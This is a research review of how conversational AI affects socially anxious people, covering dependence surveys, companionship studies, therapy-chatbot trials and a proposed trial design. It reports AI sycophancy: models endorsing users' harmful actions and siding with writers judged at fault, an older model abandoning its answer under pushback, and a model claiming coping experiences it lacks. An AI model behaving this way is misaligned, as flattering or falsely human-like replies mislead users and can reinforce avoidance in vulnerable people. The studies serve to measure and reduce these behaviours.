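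Other researchers have fitted models to the same kind of data with the variables in different orders. Hu, Mao and Kim put social anxiety first, with loneliness and rumination linking it to problematic use. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Loneliness and problematic use of conversational artificial intelligence among college students*, surveyed 400 undergraduates and put loneliness first and social anxiety after it. Yao and colleagues started with self-esteem, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How self-efficacy influences Chinese university students' GenAI dependency*, started with self-efficacy. Each order is plausible, and a significant result for one is not evidence against the others.

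Yao and colleagues' model predicted problematic use clearly better than the three alternatives they compared it with, but this comparison can't show whether problematic use makes people more anxious.

### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

Surveys can be more informative when they cover what people use a chatbot for. Before its one-year follow-up of Character.AI users, the same research group published *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), based on a survey of 1,131 American adults who used the app. Of these, 237 also donated their chats, a total of 464,687 messages.

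Estimates of how many people use the app for companionship vary with the question asked. Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their chatbot. Someone may open the app for entertainment and still come to think of a character as a friend.

Those who named companionship as their main purpose scored lower than other users on a measure of well-being that covered life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The paper calls its coefficients standardised, but an intercept of 4.57 indicates that they are points on the well-being scale, so they aren't directly comparable with the coefficients in the other surveys.

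The gap was wider among people who used the app more intensively. It would be easy to conclude that heavy companionship use goes with especially low well-being, but the coefficients suggest something else. A one-standard-deviation increase in intensity went with a change in well-being of

0.30 for people with other main purposes, and

0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 for people seeking companionship.

So heavier users who came for other reasons reported higher well-being, while among those who came for companionship, intensity made almost no difference.

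The findings on disclosure are more worrying. Among people seeking companionship, those more willing to confide in chatbots reported lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). In the donated chats, 18% of high-disclosure conversations involved suicidal thoughts. People in distress have more to confide, so confiding may not have caused the distress. Neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers instead identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbot.

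People with fewer close contacts were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they also had lower well-being. The gap in well-being associated with companionship use shrank to −0.22 in an analysis that adjusted for the number of close contacts, although that analysis also left out intensity of use. At least some of the gap therefore probably reflects isolation. The researchers found no sign that the link between having few contacts and low well-being was weaker among people who used chatbots for company (0.07, *p* = 0.51). It should have been weaker if chatbots made up for missing friends.

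### Addiction, attachment or neither

Researchers disagree about what to call heavy or emotional use of chatbots. Yan argues that dependence should mean impaired control or harm to someone's life, and that neither frequent use nor fondness for a chatbot is enough. Of the 51 publications in Yan's review, 22 contained original evidence about how people use chatbots or what happens to users. Yan judged the evidence about cause and effect to be weak in 16 of these, moderate in 6, and strong in none. On this view, research hasn't yet established a disorder, and calling users addicted treats a new habit as an illness before anyone has shown that it impairs them.

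Yan worked alone, kept no full record of the searches, and excluded preprints, where experiments in a fast-moving field often appear first. The review may therefore understate the evidence of both harm and benefit. But its main criticism applies to the surveys in this section. Yao and colleagues, for instance, adopt a theory that heavy internet use is an understandable way of coping, but measure it with statements adapted from an addiction questionnaire.

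The dispute over attachment is partly about whether a bond can be one-way. Attachment theory describes how people seek closeness and comfort from those who care for them. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines the bond with an AI as one-way, which would make it different in kind from a bond between two people. According to the HBS AI Institute's *Future Proof with AI*, Julian De Freitas, who led the early research on companions and loneliness, argues that attachment theory explains these relationships well because they draw on the same psychological systems people use to give and receive care. Researchers at Waseda University in Japan also use the theory to study how people relate to chatbots, according to Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?*

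The two sides disagree about whether a user's feelings alone are enough to count as attachment, though both could accept that someone may badly miss a chatbot that doesn't miss them. The surveys can't settle this, since a person can score high on closeness in either case. For treatment, it matters more whether the bond makes it easier or harder to approach people.

Some reasons for concern don't depend on either label. Some users report trying and failing to cut down. Yao and colleagues describe heavy users who turned to social media during a ChatGPT outage, some of whom "felt like a child who lost their mom in the grocery store". Yan cites a qualitative study in which Replika users described distress linked to their bond with the chatbot and to the app's instability. Studies using different questionnaires and different samples, though mostly Chinese ones, have also found a link between social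 anxiety and reliance. This link would matter even if anxiety always came first, because the people who rely most on chatbots would often be those who most need practice with people.

Socially anxious users could also be harmed in ways that an addiction questionnaire would miss. For example, someone might have ChatGPT word every message to avoid phoning anyone, and go a year without making a call. They would still score low on loss of control if they used it for only ten minutes a day, felt no urge to cut down and stayed calm when it was offline for an afternoon.

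## Tests of how the models respond: validation, agreement and human-like talk

Whether someone uses a chatbot to avoid people depends partly on how the chatbot replies. Suppose a woman types, "It's my colleague's birthday party tonight. I'll have nothing to say and they'll all wonder why I came. I think I'll tell her I'm ill."

One chatbot might reply, "That sounds exhausting, and you don't owe anyone your evening. Staying in is a good way to look after yourself. Shall I write the message?" Another might reply, "No wonder you're dreading it. But how sure are you that they'll wonder why you came? You could go for half an hour, ask two people how they know her, and see how they react."

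Neither reply blames her, which matters because fear of blame may be why she hasn't told anyone else. But the first also agrees with her prediction and her plan, which helps her miss the evening that could have shown whether she was right. The second accepts her dread and treats the prediction as something she can check.

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic reply can contradict the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you". Socially anxious people often criticise themselves, so they may often get this kind of reassurance.

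### How often models take the user's side

The best-known study of sycophancy in personal advice, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first appeared as a preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). *Science* published an expanded version under the same title in March 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They picked posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. On ordinary requests for advice, human answers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. (That figure, and the widely quoted overall figure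 of 49%, are probably differences in percentage points, since nobody can calculate a percentage increase over the forum's 0%.)

The rates for advice and harmful actions leave out every reply that didn't take a clear side:

endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + objecting replies).

For a typical model, only 29% of the advice requests (885 of 3,027) and 22% of the statements (1,432 of 6,560) produced a reply that counted, so the models didn't openly endorse half of all the prompts. But the excluded replies include those that helped without comment, as a chatbot would if it wrote the woman's excuse for her. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

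### What agreement does to a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. Afterwards they rated how much they were in the right and how much they agreed with three statements about repairing the relationship, such as "I should apologize for what happened".

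The table shows the estimated effect of an approving reply, compared with a disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

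All these effects were statistically significant. Of the participants who had read an approving reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 75% of the others. Participants also trusted the approving model more and were more willing to use it again. Neither a friendly tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply made a detectable difference to how they judged the conflict.

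The choice of comparison model makes these results hard to apply to social anxiety. In the live chat, the researchers told the other model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people stubborn and how much came from disapproval making them contrite. The researchers left out a neutral model because participants often took neutral replies as approval. A chatbot that condemns its users is the kind of listener a socially anxious person hopes to avoid, and its replies aren't much like the second reply to the woman with the party.

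People with social anxiety may also be too quick to think they are in the wrong. Someone who apologises for things nobody noticed could benefit from feeling more in the right. The experiments measured personality and attitudes to AI, but social anxiety is not among the listed measures.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later set of five experiments, did include a neutral model. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to support users' views. For the neutral version, they had a second model remove validating language from each reply. Myra Cheng, who led the earlier study, also worked on this one, so it isn't an independent check.

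In another study, of 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, after one conversation with the agreeing model than after one with the neutral model. These measures differ from willingness to apologise, but the results suggest that some of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the disapproving model.

But participants rated the agreeing model higher than the neutral one on emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and esteem support (*d* = 0.73). So accepting words can feel like esteem support even when they don't come from a person. Cohen and Wills's review of human support left open whether this was possible.

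In another experiment, 592 people named someone they would normally ask about a personal situation, then discussed the situation with one of the models. Those who got the agreeing model expected that making that person understand them would take slightly more effort (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (*d* = 0.26). Both effects are small, but either could discourage someone who already dreads phoning a friend from making the call.

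The longest experiment, the three-week Oxford and Stanford study mentioned earlier, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeing, neutral or challenging model or to no AI. People with the agreeing model rated their satisfaction with real-world interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one (*d* = 0.20). Both groups talked to an AI equally often, which suggests that agreement, not just time spent with a chatbot, affected satisfaction.

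They didn't spend detectably less time with others, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. People with weaker social ties were no more affected than others on the main outcomes. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects of agreement may be weaker in ordinary use.

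### When a chatbot talks like a person

A model can also seem like company by talking as if it were a person. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2024 for 14 such behaviours, including expressing empathy, validating the user, and claiming feelings or a body. A language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of the four. Three models, including one of the four tested, then judged which replies showed each behaviour, except for the use of words such as "I", which the researchers counted.

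Validation and first-person pronouns were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of the messages from all four models. Human-like behaviours were most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching, and less common when the topic was careers or planning. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test that stops after one question would miss many of them. The researchers wrote the opening messages to draw out human-like talk ("What was your favourite thing to do as a child?"), so the frequencies don't describe typical use.

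The researchers then tested whether the behaviours affected real people. They randomly assigned 1,101 adults to talk for 10 to 20 minutes to a version of Google's Gemini that showed either many of the behaviours or few. People rated the version that showed many as more human-like, at 4.0 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 for the other.

One of the paper's examples involves social anxiety. The simulated user gets anxious at parties and asks how the model copes with uncomfortable situations. Although it has no such experiences, the model replies that it finds deep breaths helpful and sometimes sets itself a small goal, such as one short conversation. It also recommends arriving early, stepping outside if things get overwhelming, and leaving early if necessary. The small goal is close to exposure, while stepping outside could easily become a safety behaviour.

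Human-like talk may affect people's attachment to a chatbot more than their judgement. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a friendly tone didn't change how people saw their conflicts. But in the 2023 survey by Hu, Mao and Kim, the link between social anxiety and problematic use was stronger among people who saw the chatbot as having more of a mind. The new evaluation didn't measure dependence, so it can't show whether making a chatbot less human-like would reduce dependence.

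### A therapy session marked by the usual standard

Treatment chatbots have to do more than listen kindly. Arthur Herbener and colleagues at Aarhus University tested whether a language model could conduct a full CBT session, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*. Sixty-five students with problems such as presentation anxiety, worry or perfectionism each had one 30-minute session. A second model tracked the time and signaled when the chatbot should move from getting acquainted to working on the problem.

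Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which researchers also use to rate human therapists. A score of 40 out of 66 counts as competent, and the chatbot reached it in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human practitioners in 18 earlier studies.

The chatbot did better than the human practitioners on general skills such as empathy, validation and collaboration. It was weaker at identifying a student's key beliefs, helping them discover things for themselves and adapting its technique to each student. It would need those skills to notice that the woman's plan depends on a prediction about what the other guests will think.

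How the chatbot compares with therapists depends on which studies the therapists' scores come from. According to the abstract of the preprint *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, the chatbot scored 0.30 standard deviations below the human average overall. It scored 0.52 above the average in the medium-quality studies and 0.08 below the average in the six best-conducted ones, though the latter difference wasn't significant. The markers knew they were assessing a chatbot, and the scale was designed for recordings, where markers can hear tone of voice.

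Herbener told Dolan that competence isn't the same as effectiveness, and that tests for chatbots may need to cover sycophancy. A therapist who validates everything could score well on warmth without ever challenging the belief that keeps a client at home.

### Warnings and choices

Legislators in California and New York have considered requiring labels on social chatbots. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three labels with 2,610 people who talked to a sycophantic model about a real conflict. One label said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

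The first label had no detectable effect. The other two, which were longer, slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but didn't significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. A small benefit remains possible. The researchers had decided in advance to rule out a useful effect only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15, and just one of the four results for the longer labels met that standard.

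Letting users choose a less agreeable chatbot may not help much either. When 500 people tried unlabelled agreeing, neutral and challenging models, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeing one. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, the same reasons socially anxious people give for liking chatbots.

### Training models to agree less

In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic used an automated classifier to study about 38,000 conversations in which people asked its chatbot, Claude, for advice about their lives. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships.

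Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back and 9% of those in which they didn't. Anthropic suggests that pushback helps explain the high rate for relationships, where it occurred in 21% of conversations compared with 15% elsewhere. But if pushback had the same effect on every topic, the extra pushback would add only

(0.21 − 0.15) × (18 − 9) ≈ 0.5 percentage points,

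out of a gap of 16. The topic itself, or hearing only one side of a story, probably matters much more.

Anthropic trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships that included this sort of pressure. It then had them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the drop came from the new training, and it used Claude to grade Claude's responses.

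In one test conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This reply is more honest and directs attention to the worry. An accurate answer is still reassurance, though, for someone who asks the same question every evening.

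### Rules on emotional reliance

OpenAI has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the concern as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment. Someone who uses ChatGPT to avoid phone calls would probably not be included in that figure.

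After retraining, an updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's policy in 97% of difficult test conversations about users relying on the chatbot, up from 50%. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from it than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the automated test checks for replies the policy forbids. A better score therefore doesn't establish that users rely on the chatbot less.

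Results also depend on where the test conversations come from. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports tests of a new voice model that can listen and speak at the same time. On invented prompts about emotional reliance, the new model scored 0.91 and the older voice model scored 0.72. On difficult prompts from real users, the new model scored 0.82 and the older one 0.88, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI notes that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous. An anxious regular user's conversations would be too.

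OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it. The rules are stricter for users under 18, the age group in which most social anxiety disorder begins. The model must not present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships, and it should encourage those who need support to talk to parents, teachers or other trusted people. Astra did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's test of these rules.

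ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions, but OpenAI's announcement includes no evidence that people take them or see more of their friends as a result. The closest evidence for usage limits is Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which people who gave up AI for two weeks had more contact with others, but a reminder that users can dismiss is a much weaker measure than giving up AI.

### Replies that lead to people

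OpenAI's 2025 announcement includes a sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI. According to the reply, the model is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". The reply also includes a question about what makes talking to the model easier. It is kind and doesn't simply agree with the user, but its question invites them to keep talking to the chatbot. A reply meant to encourage exposure might instead include a question about whom the user could speak to tomorrow and what they expect to happen.

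A chatbot may need some warmth for people to take up such a suggestion. In the three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people were more inclined to act on advice from the agreeing model than from the neutral or challenging one. But the agreeing model may simply have recommended what they already wanted to do, and a socially anxious person often wants to stay at home. Researchers could test whether a warm reply can also get someone to a party by randomly assigning different replies to people with a real invitation and recording who goes.

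## What is known about people with severe social anxiety

People with severe social anxiety seem more willing than others to use a chatbot for support, and they could be harmed most if it helps them avoid people. But researchers have studied them almost entirely in structured treatment programmes. Most studies of companions and assistants that people use on their own either involved participants with mild symptoms or didn't measure social anxiety.

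### Who took part

| Study | Average LSAS score at the start | Who could not take part | Who gave final data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hlynsson and colleagues, AI therapists | 73.0 | People with severe depression, a high risk of suicide, other current therapy or recently changed medication | 46 of 68 treated, 29 of 34 on the waitlist |
| Hlynsson and colleagues, written feedback | 73.4 | The same | 96 of 176 with feedback, 20 of 44 with self-help, 37 of 43 on the waitlist |
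| Kim and colleagues, companion chatbot | 25.3 | People with suicidal thoughts or signs of severe mental illness | 176 of 215 without suicidal thoughts |
| Guingrich and Graziano, companion chatbot | Not measured | No mental health exclusion listed | 155 of 183 |
| Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI | Not measured | No mental health exclusion listed | 500 of 625 |

The average Swedish participant scored well above the high-risk threshold of 60. If scores in the Korean study followed a bell curve, only about one of the 176 students would have reached 60, and probably none would have reached 73.

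The difference in severity may be smaller than these scores suggest. Kim and colleagues cite earlier Korean research in which a patient group averaged 30.6 on the scale and university students averaged 19.2. People may score lower on the Korean version, in which case the students in this study were about halfway between ordinary students and patients.

The small studies of rehearsal don't provide the missing evidence about people with severe social anxiety. All ten users of *VChatter* scored at least 60, but none had a diagnosis of social anxiety disorder. Wang and colleagues excluded people with severe symptoms from their test of imagined scenes.

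Researchers can recruit severely anxious people for trials. The meta-analysis *Comparative effectiveness of non-pharmacological interventions for social anxiety disorder in adults* grouped studies by how anxious participants were at the start, with 71 in the severe group, 24 in the moderate to severe group and only three in the mild to moderate group. Research on everyday chatbot use, by contrast, includes few severely anxious people.

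Some severely anxious people probably took part in the everyday studies without anyone knowing. Hlynsson and colleagues cite an estimate that about 7.4% of American adults have social anxiety disorder in a given year. At that rate, about 46 of the 625 people in the experiment on giving up AI would have had it. A questionnaire could have identified them, but a comparison within a group of 46 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, far larger than any the experiment found.

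The Swedish trials also excluded people who were severely depressed or suicidal as well as socially anxious, who are among those of most concern. The screening was imperfect, since starting scores in the feedback trial went up to 24 on a depression scale with a cutoff of 20. Still, the results mostly apply to people who were very socially anxious but otherwise fairly stable.

### How dropout can change the result

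A treatment can look better than it was if people who aren't improving drop out before the final questionnaire. In both Swedish trials, people in treatment were much more likely to drop out than people on the waitlist, who still had a treatment to look forward to.

*Anna vs. Judith* shows how much this can matter. Hlynsson and colleagues counted people as having responded to treatment if their SPIN score fell by at least 30%, and calculated the response rates among those who answered the questionnaire. The last column of the table instead counts everyone who didn't answer as not having responded to treatment.

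| Group and time | Responded, of those who answered | Responded, of all 34 assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Psychodynamic, four weeks | 9 of 22 (41%) | 26% |
| CBT, four weeks | 9 of 24 (38%) | 26% |
| Waitlist, four weeks | 10 of 29 (34%) | 29% |
| Psychodynamic, one month later | 12 of 20 (60%) | 35% |
| CBT, one month later | 12 of 23 (52%) | 35% |
| Waitlist, one month later | 8 of 31 (26%) | 24% |

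On the stricter count, people on the waitlist did slightly better than those in either treatment at four weeks, and the treatments' large lead a month later shrinks to 11 or 12 percentage points. This count is probably too strict, because some people stop answering once they feel better. People's starting anxiety didn't significantly predict who stopped answering, but that doesn't show whether those people had been improving.

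One can do a similar check on the feedback trial. Suppose that everyone who left was exactly as anxious at the end as at the start. In the feedback groups, the 96 people who finished averaged 26.2 and the starting average was 40.2, so the overall average would be

(96 × 26.2 + 80 × 40.2) / 176 ≈ 32.6.

The same calculation gives 32.6 for self-help and 40.4 for the waitlist, so the advantage of self-help would be about 8 points instead of the published 13.6. The programme would have helped a good deal even on this pessimistic assumption.

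Dropout could more easily distort the comparison between AI and human feedback because the difference is so small. In each group, 48 of 88 people finished, but the two sets of finishers could still have been different kinds of people. If the AI feedback put off people who were struggling, while the human feedback put off people who were already better, the finishers' results would make the AI feedback look more effective than it was.

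### Negative effects and safety checks

Both Swedish trials asked treated participants about 20 possible negative effects. In the feedback trial (Hlynsson and colleagues), people reported an average of 4.1. About 47% had felt more anxious, and 44% said old, painful memories had resurfaced. Some extra anxiety is expected when people face what they fear. Those with AI feedback reported 0.7 more negative effects than those with human feedback, but the difference wasn't significant (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 2.0).

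Eleven people, or 9.8% of those who answered, reported suicidal thoughts. The trial had screened out people at significant risk of suicide, but not everyone who had ever had such thoughts. The researchers give no matching figure from before treatment or from the waitlist, so the trial can't show whether the treatment made suicidal thoughts more or less common. They recorded no serious adverse events attributable to the treatment.

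In *Anna vs. Judith*, 34 of the 45 treated people who answered reported at least one negative effect. Unpleasant memories had resurfaced for 23 of them, and 21 blamed the treatment for this. The other 23 treated people didn't answer, so the share of all treated people who blamed the treatment for unpleasant memories could be from 31% to 65%. The CBT group reported about as many negative effects as the psychodynamic group.

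A memory that resurfaces may be a useful part of therapy or simply upsetting, which can depend on whether anyone helps the person with it. People using the AI therapists had little human help. A psychologist contacted those excluded for suicide risk before the trial, but nobody checked for suicide risk during it. Participants could flag a bad reply for a psychologist to review, but none did. The researchers couldn't have noticed a worrying conversation themselves because the app encrypted messages on participants' phones.

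The feedback trial had more supervision, since a psychologist read every AI message and participants answered two questions about depression each week, neither of them about suicidal thoughts. In the Korean study, clinical psychologists and psychiatrists were ready to refer anyone who expressed discomfort. Hlynsson and colleagues recommend that future AI treatments check in with people whose symptoms worsen and pass them to a human when distress exceeds a set level.

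### People with ADHD or autism

About 30% of the participants in *Anna vs. Judith* reported a diagnosis of ADHD or autism. They finished treatment with SPIN scores about 6.6 points higher than other participants, after adjusting for starting anxiety, age and alliance with the assistant (*d* = 0.76). The researchers suggest that AI therapy demands a lot of self-organisation, which people with these conditions may find hard.

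However, this result comes from only 38 people, of whom perhaps a dozen had a diagnosis. With so few people, the analysis could reliably detect only effects of 1.20 or more. Smaller effects tend to reach significance when chance has exaggerated them, so the true difference is probably less than 6.6 points.

The analysis also left out the waitlist group, so it isn't clear that people with ADHD or autism benefited less from the AI. They might have improved less than others over those weeks even without treatment. The feedback trial doesn't resolve this, because it recorded only whether people had ever been evaluated for these conditions (50 had) and gives no separate results for them.

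### Whether severity changes the benefit

A chatbot could help severely anxious people more than others because they have more room to improve. It could also help them less, or harm them, because they have more reason to use it to avoid people. Finding out takes a control group at each level of severity. In an equation,

final anxiety = *a* + *b* × starting anxiety + *c* × chatbot + *d* × (chatbot × starting anxiety),

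where "chatbot" is 1 for people who got one and 0 for the control group. Here *b* describes how far anxious people stay anxious without a chatbot, and *d* describes how the chatbot's effect changes with severity. A negative *d* means that it helps the most anxious people more.

Kim and colleagues found that students who started out more anxious also ended up more anxious, with a coefficient of 0.92. This may sound as if the chatbot did little for anxious students, but it isn't a test of that. Everyone in the study had the chatbot, so the equation reduces to

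final anxiety = (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*) × starting anxiety,

and 0.92 is an estimate of *b* + *d*. If *b* is 1.02 and *d* is −0.10, the chatbot helped the most anxious students more. If *b* is 0.82 and *d* is 0.10, it helped them less. The data would look the same either way. *Anna vs. Judith* has the same limitation, because the researchers examined starting anxiety only among people who were treated.

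Other evidence suggests that people with worse symptoms might benefit more, but it has similar weaknesses. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, people who were more depressed or anxious improved much more over two weeks. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, and few participants had severe symptoms. The meta-analysis *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* found an effect size for anxiety of 0.41 in people with both depressive and anxiety symptoms, compared with 0.15 in people with only one. But the two effect sizes come from different studies, which may also have used different chatbots and control groups.

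The trial of the chatbot Kai is more informative because it had control groups. ConsultantLive reports that among students who started with clinical levels of general anxiety, 57.9% dropped below that level with Kai, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waitlist. This suggests that a chatbot can help people with fairly serious anxiety, but the trial's outcome was general rather than social anxiety. The figures also don't show that these students benefited more than those with milder symptoms, who were already below the clinical level.

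Guingrich and Graziano came closest to testing whether a companion chatbot affects more vulnerable people differently. They divided the 78 people who finished the chatbot condition into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism and social health. The two groups reported effects of similar size on their social lives.

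But this measure didn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. Participants rated the chatbot's effect from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), and the researchers used the distance from 4, so answers of 1 and 7 both scored 3. If the chatbot had harmed every vulnerable user and helped everyone else by the same amount, this test would have shown no difference between the two groups.

### Teenagers

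Social anxiety tends to peak between the ages of 13 and 23, according to research cited in *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. But the Swedish trials admitted only adults, whose average age was 41.

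Trials with younger people have mostly looked at anxiety in general. The meta-analysis *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled 18 studies of adolescents and young adults and found that chatbots reduced anxiety by 0.37 standard deviations compared with control groups (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.58). The results varied so much between studies that this average may not predict the effect of any particular chatbot.

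Researchers have also developed online treatments for socially anxious teenagers that don't use a language model. Leigh, Nicol-Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Adolescents' experience of receiving internet-delivered cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, interviewed 17 people aged 15 to 18 who had used an online version of Clark's therapy. The participants were very satisfied with it, but they also had a therapist's help. *Effectiveness of Unguided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Subthreshold Social Anxiety Disorder* describes a trial of ten text-based sessions without a therapist, for 77 high school and university students whose symptoms did not meet the threshold for the disorder.

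In *Prevention and Treatment of Social Anxiety Disorder in Adolescents*, Walder, Berger and Schmidt (2023) plan to test whom a guided online programme helps most. They note that adolescents often avoid face-to-face therapy because they feel it gives them too little autonomy and anonymity. A chatbot offers both, so teenagers may well use one even if it hasn't been tested. In *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*, Chiauzzi, Robinson and colleagues (2023) planned a trial for adolescents using the scripted chatbot Woebot.

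### Harm outside trials

News reports have described serious harm from relationships with chatbots, and Guingrich and Graziano cite some of these reports as a reason for testing vulnerable users separately. The reports show that such harm is possible, but not how common it is or whether socially anxious people are at greater risk.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared the social media posts of people who used AI companions with those of three other groups. Expressions of loneliness rose more among the companion users, by an estimated 63% to 106% depending on the comparison. But people often turn to a companion because they are becoming lonely, and statistical matching can't fully rule out that this explains the difference. The study didn't select people for social anxiety.

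Some users also report benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. These are self-reports with no comparison group, so they have much the same weakness as the reports of harm.

Most people who are assigned a companion don't seem to become dependent on it. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's experiment, 14 of 65 people had kept using the chatbot, while 40 of 65 had kept playing the word games. But these people hadn't sought out a companion, and someone who downloads one because they are afraid of people might find it much harder to give up. Kim and colleagues warn that compulsive use could be a risk for highly socially anxious users, although they didn't measure it. Armstrong's patient Hailey, the best-described case of reliance, didn't have social anxiety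 disorder.

### A trial that would close the gap

A trial could answer much of this by randomly assigning severely and mildly anxious people to the kinds of chatbot they already use. With four groups, researchers could tell the main explanations apart.

| Group | What participants do for ten minutes a day | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Talk about their lives with a companion or general assistant | The effect of everyday use |
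| Chatbot that encourages exposure | Talk to the same model, which helps them plan and review contact with people | Whether the replies make the difference |
| Human partner | Text another participant | Whether a person does more good than a machine |
| Journal | Write about their day, with no AI | What happens with the same attention to one's problems but no partner |

The human partner and journal groups follow an experiment with first-year students, described in an abstract that beSpacific posted. Half the participants should score between 30 and 59 on the Liebowitz Social Anxiety Scale (LSAS) and half 60 or more, and an interview should establish who has social anxiety disorder. Researchers should randomise the two halves separately, as Zhao and colleagues did with heavier and lighter ChatGPT users, so that each group has the same mix of lower and higher scorers.

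Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting a difference between the effects in two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large effect in the whole sample. For two groups, the number who must finish is roughly

*N* ≈ (11.2 / difference in effects)².

To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the chatbot's effect on severely anxious people and its effect on mildly anxious people, researchers would need about 1,400 people to finish the study across any two groups they compare, or 2,800 across all four. If a fifth dropped out, they would have to enrol 3,500, which is less than a third of the number in the French experiment on daily AI conversations. Adjusting for participants' anxiety at the start would reduce the number needed somewhat.

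A trial's main outcome should be participants' contact with people, recorded as it happens. *The Right Fit* (2026) shows that this is practical. Its 157 participants reported 10,547 social interactions in two weeks, nearly five a day each, which the researchers related to participants' levels of social anxiety. A trial could also end with a test, such as a conversation with strangers, watched by observers who don't know which group each participant was in. The SPIN would measure anxiety, and a separate rating after each chat would measure comfort.

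A study lasting a few weeks would be too short. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which a relationship-seeking AI put users in a slightly better mood than a relationship-avoiding one, but this advantage faded with repeated use. By the end, the relationship-seeking AI had made no detectable difference to users' emotional or social health. Three months of use would give habits time to form. Participants could then stop using the chatbot for two weeks to test whether they can manage without it, and answer a final questionnaire at six months.

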